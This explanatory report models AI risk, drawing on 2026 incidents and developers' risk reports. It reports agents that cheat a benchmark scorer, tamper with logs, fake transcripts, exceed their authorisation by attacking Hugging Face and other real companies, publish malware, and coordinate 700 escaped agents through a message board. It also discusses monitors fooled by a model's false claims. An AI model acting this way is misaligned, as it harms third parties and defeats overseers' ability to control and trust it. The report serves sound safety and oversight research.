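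Agents regained internet access early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. They first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and the attack continued until 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

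OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, eight days after the first theft of data. A separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems triggered it, so OpenAI might have taken longer to notice if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face. In the five hours after the alert, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders removed the agents' accounts in the first hours of 20 July, at least 12 hours after the alert, and informed Hugging Face later that day. By 23 July staff had reported that every model in the research model's family was shut down, but they then found another one running and stopped it on 29 July.

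Detection was therefore only part of the problem. On 27 June the responders knew about the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board and its significance. An event tree with a single branch for "detected in time" would count 27 June as a success.

OpenAI also had time to act, because the agents took about 76 hours after regaining internet access to obtain their first data from Hugging Face. Even a response that took a day would have prevented the theft.

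OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made with hindsight, and an earlier alert would not have helped if staff had again let the run continue, so the rule to pause when in doubt is probably the more important change.

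### How 1,200 isolated agents worked together

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

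The two investigations differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI concludes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR, as noze summarises it, concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason to break in.

OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing impossible tasks would be a simple precaution, although it is hard to tell an impossible task from one that is too difficult for current models.

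The records may not be fully reliable. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked material. OpenAI says the models tried to tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the doubt is another reason to keep logs out of the agent's reach, as the October practices advise.

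### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

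In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

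In July Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and cautiously noted that the newest of the three models had behaved best. It revised both judgements in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. Its researchers had rerun the models from different points in the transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

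Anthropic now sees two problems in the models as well as the misconfiguration. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. This matters for a risk model because, if the models contribute to the problem, disconnecting the test machines won't fully solve it, and the next misconfiguration is likely to cause harm too.

The September assessment roughly measured the models' contribution by simulating a misconfigured test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures provide some of the propensity data that Carlucci and colleagues described as missing, but they apply to only one kind of test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

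Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preventing misconfigurations would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

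### Google, Meta and the shared testing firm

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during tests by Irregular in May. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google informed the companies but made no public announcement, reasoning that its safety measures had worked. It confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

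Irregular had also run tests involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular's spokesperson says the problem at Google was the same one that affected other AI companies. Meta said that its own case did not involve an escape from a secure test environment or an advanced cyberattack.

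These incidents are therefore weaker evidence about the industry than four unrelated failures would be. One supplier's mistake can affect several developers at once.

### How long detection and notification took

The table gives dates for these incidents and two others, with a dash where a date is missing. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a non-public part of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

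| Incident | Harmful action | Developer noticed | Activity stopped | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July (8 days) | From 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (at most 54 days) | — | 10 September (83 days) |
| Anthropic, first three test incidents | From April | 24 July (12 to 16 weeks for the earliest) | Tests stopped 23 July | 27 July |
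| Anthropic, fourth test incident | January | August (at least 6 months) | — | By September |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) |
| Google, three companies | May | By late July (at most 13 weeks) | May, by the model itself | — |

TechRadar's opinion article about the victims of AI agents gives three delays: 72 days before Anthropic noticed the false tip, 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia, and about four months before Google confirmed its incidents. The first is correct, since the police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the same dates. The police heard about it nine days after Anthropic noticed.

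The second figure is a day too long. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, and OpenAI's email arrived 83 days later, on 10 September Australian time. The extra day probably came from counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

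Google's four-month figure runs from the incidents to its public confirmation of them. Irregular says it told all the affected companies in late July, at least seven weeks before that confirmation. The figure is therefore a fair measure of how long the public waited, but it doesn't reliably show how long detection took.

In the Medicare case, most of the delay was on OpenAI's side. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, but did not send the email until 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records, so the delay probably did little damage this time.

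With delays this long, the benefits agency would take an average of 54 days to notice a wrong refusal instead of 4, and its chance of responding late would rise from 24% to about 75%, according to the response-time formula. The agency would probably do better because refused claimants complain, whereas most of the organisations in the table didn't know that anything had happened.

The table may also make detection look faster than it is, because it lists only incidents that someone has already found and so leaves out those with the longest detection delays.

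### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed without live internet access, and OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment.

In September OpenAI stopped much more work than it had in the summer, and for 11 days, although the event that prompted the pause seems to have been smaller. On 27 June the on-call staff had let a single evaluation continue, and after the discovery of 5 July the tests had restarted within two days.

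A pause is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. As an invented example, suppose that an 11-day pause costs $20 million and would certainly prevent a serious attack that would otherwise cost $1 billion. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%. Stopping one evaluation for a day might cost $100,000, which on the same assumptions would be worthwhile if the chance were above 1 in 10,000. By this reasoning, the on-call staff in June needed very little evidence to justify a short halt.

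The pause also shows that isolation failed again two months after the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI had begun tightening its network restrictions. A modeller should therefore assign some chance to another escape even after the company has fixed the cause of the last one.

### What incident databases count

Databases of AI incidents rely largely on public reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise events and classify them as incidents or hazards. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September but covers break-ins at three organisations between April and July.

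The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event under one incident number. The Medicare case, for example, is incident 1707 and has five reports. A phishing campaign from November 2025 is incident 1275, so the database has added more than 400 incidents since it recorded that one. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the database's entries by type of risk and severity. This classification makes the entries easier to analyse, but it can't add events that nobody reported.

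The totals depend on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident, as about 700 if each participating agent is counted, or as more than 17,600 if each action that Hugging Face counted is included, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The TechRadar article says that the four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, while its author counted over 80.

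At least part of the increase in reports from July to September came from people starting to look. Hugging Face's disclosure in July helped OpenAI find its own role, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI's later review of past runs uncovered the Medicare case. Some of the reported events had happened in January, April, May and June, so the report dates do not by themselves show a sudden increase in failures.

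Other events never reach a database. Google saw no need to announce an incident in which its model had stopped by itself, although risk modellers need such cases to learn how often models stop by themselves. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a September letter to Anthropic that the company had not answered when asked how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers.

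Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate without the number of uses. Anthropic's reports are unusual because they include totals. Its first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Its later search found seven among 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because the later search included many transcripts in which the model had no internet access or had not been told to attack anything.

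A modeller would need different rates. To estimate how often a misconfigured test leads to harm, they would divide the number of harmful runs by the number of runs that actually had internet access by mistake. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, they would need data from ordinary use, where the models have their normal safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its released products.

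### Which methods would have anticipated the incidents

Hazard analysis comes closest to describing these incidents. Mylius's STPA study described security staff who detect a problem but leave the agent running because of research pressure. OpenAI's staff also left an agent running on 27 June, although it is unclear whether research pressure played any part. Carlucci and colleagues found that no one had been named to decide when to pause a model if confidence in it drops. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes clarifying who may pause or terminate activity and who approves resuming it. STPA also looks for causes like Anthropic's false belief about its test machines.

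A fault tree could have included the package server as a shared cause. The sandboxes' isolation and the separation between agents both depended partly on that server, so the event "agents take control of the server" would have appeared under both branches. Nobody knew about all of the server's weaknesses beforehand, but an analyst could have included this event without knowing how agents might take control.

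The incidents contradict the assumption that agents in separate sandboxes act independently. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they are independent, 1.2 agents escape on average, and there is a 70% chance that at least one does. If the first to escape shares the method and 700 agents end up using it, the average rises to about 490. The chance of any escape is the same, but when one happens, the response team has to deal with 700 escaped agents instead of a few. Cheating spread between agents in a similar way in Vaid's experiments.

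Safeguards were not independent either. Both companies had turned off some safeguards because they trusted the test environment to be isolated, so when isolation failed, the agents had fewer checks than a released product would have. Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they treated the model's false claim that its environment was simulated as true. That claim would have undermined both the model's own restraint and the monitoring of it.

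Reliability testers worry that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Here, models that treated the real internet as part of a test did things they might otherwise have refused to do. Risk modellers therefore can't assume that a model will always look safer than it is when it knows it is being tested, or that tests are harmless.

Some of the most useful safeguards belonged to other organisations. Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI knew about it, the public software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package, and a spam filter stopped the false tip from reaching Philadelphia's investigators. None of these required the developer to know what its agent was doing. But the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. A risk model could include outside detection as a separate branch, with a probability well below 1.

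## Developers' risk reports and outside reviews of them

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (the 2026 break-ins). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The rating comes from a risk report, in which a developer combines evidence about its models, monitoring and other safeguards to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

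### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic tried out the risk report format in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of autonomous actions leading to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic promises a report every three to six months under its current policy, but that it can change the policy whenever it likes.

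Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims:

| Part of the argument | Claims |
|---|---|
| What the models can do | 1. They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| What they are inclined to do | 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low; 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely; 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
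| Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | 5. Likely, if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts; 6. Somewhat likely, if it is unknown and pervasive |
| Whether anything is missing | 7. The list of threats is sufficient; 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

This argument resembles an event tree that uses words instead of numbers for the probabilities. For a catastrophe to happen, a model must be capable of causing one, it must pursue a harmful goal, and the safeguards must fail. Claim 6 is the weakest. If a model were misaligned in everything it did and nobody knew, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. In that case, the argument depends mostly on claims 1 and 3.

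Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for Claim 3: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. It says each makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". This conclusion is reasonable if the lines of evidence are at least partly independent.

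Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and it passes two tests that each catch 70% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to 2.2%. If every misaligned model that passes the first test also passes the second, the chance falls only to 7%. A misaligned model that can recognise tests might evade several of them in the same way. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also thinks its models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe.

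The monitoring evidence is in an appendix. Some monitors check records after a model has acted, while sandboxes and code review are meant to block harmful actions before they happen. Claim 5 therefore treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Anthropic gave less attention to the response to an alert, which takes up at most two pages of the safeguards appendix in the February report.

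A safeguard also has to be switched on to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report, a gap in the filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. If 2% of traffic bypasses a filter that misses 1% of the dangerous requests it checks, and dangerous requests are equally common in both streams, the overall miss rate is about 3%, and two thirds of the misses come from unfiltered traffic. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the public, so the real gap may have mattered less than its size suggests. But a modeller who used only the filter's test results would have left out the gap. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a similar disclosure, an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

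Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing these lapses. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is itself about Claude models. Claude may well notice mistakes in the argument, but its approval provides little independent evidence.

### METR's review of October 2026

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but had serious doubts about the argument for it. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

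The reason for a low risk rating affects how long it will stay low. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 2% chance that it is able to, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is then 0.05%. If the next model has a 40% chance of being able to, the risk rises to 1%, 20 times as high, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are rising rapidly and getting harder to measure, so a company that relies on its models' limited capability might not notice when they become more capable. METR's review also appeared 14 weeks after the date the report covers, a long time when capabilities are rising this quickly.

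The doubt about detection makes the rating less informative. Suppose a company's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is not. A reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be only 84% sure after seeing that rating.

METR saw an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would therefore have had no way to tell that they were overestimating the monitoring.

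Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not inspect the monitoring. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed after it received the company's comments.

### Anthropic's replies and redactions

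METR had more access for its next review, in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before.

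Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for this study, and that the company redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, replying for the company, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own work.

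That is a fair commercial reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR did have the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR used that right to disclose that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing.

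An earlier exchange suggests that a critical review can change a risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. By May, METR (2026) had written an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described.

### Safety cases

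OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a top claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's eight claims have much the same form. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves from there to release.

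Jackson and colleagues point out that a safety case doesn't have to cover every risk or estimate any probabilities, and that its claims can be hard to verify. They recommend including a risk model in the safety case's evidence. The risk model lists the routes to harm and their probabilities, and the safety case gives the reasons those numbers justify a decision.

For the benefits agency, the top claim might be that the agent will cause fewer than 10 serious harms a year. Separate smaller claims would cover the agent's errors, the reviewers and the response team. Suppose the agency knows the agent makes 100 harmful errors a year. Its reviewers missed 20 of 100 planted errors, and its response team was late in 5 of 20 drills. The risk model's central estimate is 5 serious harms a year, which seems to support the top claim.

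The 95% interval for the miss rate extends to 29%, and the interval for a late response to 49%. If both rates were at their upper limits, there would be about 14 harms a year. This is a cautious figure because both rates are unlikely to be that high, but the agency can't yet rule it out. More drills would help most, because there were only 20. The safety case also has to defend the assumption that the planted errors and drills were as difficult as real errors and incidents, which the intervals don't cover.

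### What the law requires of a risk assessment

The EU's Code of Practice asks providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to estimate systemic risks and, under Measure 3.3, to model them. It calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what those methods are. A provider could plausibly comply with either a Bayesian network or a few pages of scenarios.

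California's SB 53 is more specific about severity. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, a risk is catastrophic if it "could plausibly contribute" to an event that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must assess these risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. This definition sets no minimum probability for the event, so two developers could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance belongs in the assessment.

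New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to adopt and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms such as automated crime and AI-assisted development of biological weapons. Developers will still need a way to judge how large those risks are.

Loss of control is especially poorly defined. Carlucci and colleagues note that SB 53 and the EU Code both cover it, but neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Some authors use the term for a temporary deviation from intended behaviour, and others for the permanent loss of human oversight. The Hugging Face attack would meet only the first definition.

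*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding on internal deployments. In thezvi's summary of the reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Exempting internal use seems unwise, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running inside OpenAI.

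These rules are all aimed at developers of the most advanced models, and none would require the benefits agency to measure how many errors its own reviewers miss.

### Who should build and check the models

A developer knows most about its own systems but has the strongest reasons to find them safe. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop therefore wanted developers to build at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to challenge or extend them using independent information. They also thought an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Assigning evaluators to developers at random can reduce the conflict of interest, because a developer then can't choose a lenient one.

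Mother Jones reports that METR's access still depends on company policy, and contrasts this with the standards of independence that apply to bank examiners. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, which should help them find problems, but they still depend on the company's goodwill.

An outside body can also write its own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers can compare the four companies because one report covers them all, which is difficult when each company writes its own. Workshop participants also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would combine independent risk models into one account. They warned that governments have pushed the climate panel towards cautious conclusions, and that AI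 companies would have similar reasons to push for low estimates.

Carlucci and colleagues propose addressing the problem of secrecy by publishing totals and giving an auditor the full operational data. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported a similar arrangement with several levels of access. They thought the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. They also suggested legally protecting companies that disclose a danger in good faith before fixing it.

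The benefits agency could publish its overall miss rate and how often it responded late. It would share the list of errors its reviewers overlook only with the auditor, because a fraudster could use that list.

Not all METR staff think confidential checking is enough. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could help set standards, and everyone could judge how good the investigators were. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR itself did not publish the prompts or code behind its Hugging Face investigation.

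The two proposals are compatible if the auditor is allowed to say whether the withheld evidence is reassuring or worrying. METR did this in October, when it said publicly that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse. If it had been allowed to say only that it had seen the full data and agreed with the rating, readers would have been more reassured than METR was.

### Numerical risk thresholds

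A rating of "low" could mean a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100 to one developer and 1 in 10,000 to another, so a regulator that accepted the rating could be accepting either. If ten developers each ran the same risk for ten years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63% at a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and 1% at 1 in 10,000.

Jackson and colleagues argue that phrases in companies' safety frameworks, such as "meaningful uplift" in the ability to make biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently. A numerical threshold can trigger a pause or a compulsory audit. If a regulator sets the threshold in advance, the developer can't decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the result.

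The objection is that the numbers look more exact than they are. When data are sparse, a small change in an assumption may move the estimate across the threshold. For example, a threshold of 10 harms a year falls between the benefits agency's two estimates, 5 and 30. Similarly, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi, so it could not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of twice that rate.

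Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises seemingly precise claims of catastrophe more broadly, and urges people to examine the routes to disaster and the mathematics behind the claims. This is a good argument against a probability given without its working, but a much weaker one against a published risk model, which people can examine in this way.

Many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk. A bound above the threshold is a good reason to act, provided the inputs are sound, but the true risk could still exceed the threshold even if the bound is below it.

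A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by setting thresholds for things an organisation can measure, such as the share of planted errors its reviewers miss. It could require the upper end of the 95% interval for this miss rate to be below 30%. Suppose reviewers at one agency missed 20 of 100 planted errors and reviewers at another missed 5 of 25. Both agencies would have a measured miss rate of 20%, but the first would just pass, with an upper end of 29%, and the second would fail, with an upper end of 41%. The second agency could then plant more errors to find out whether its reviewers are good enough.
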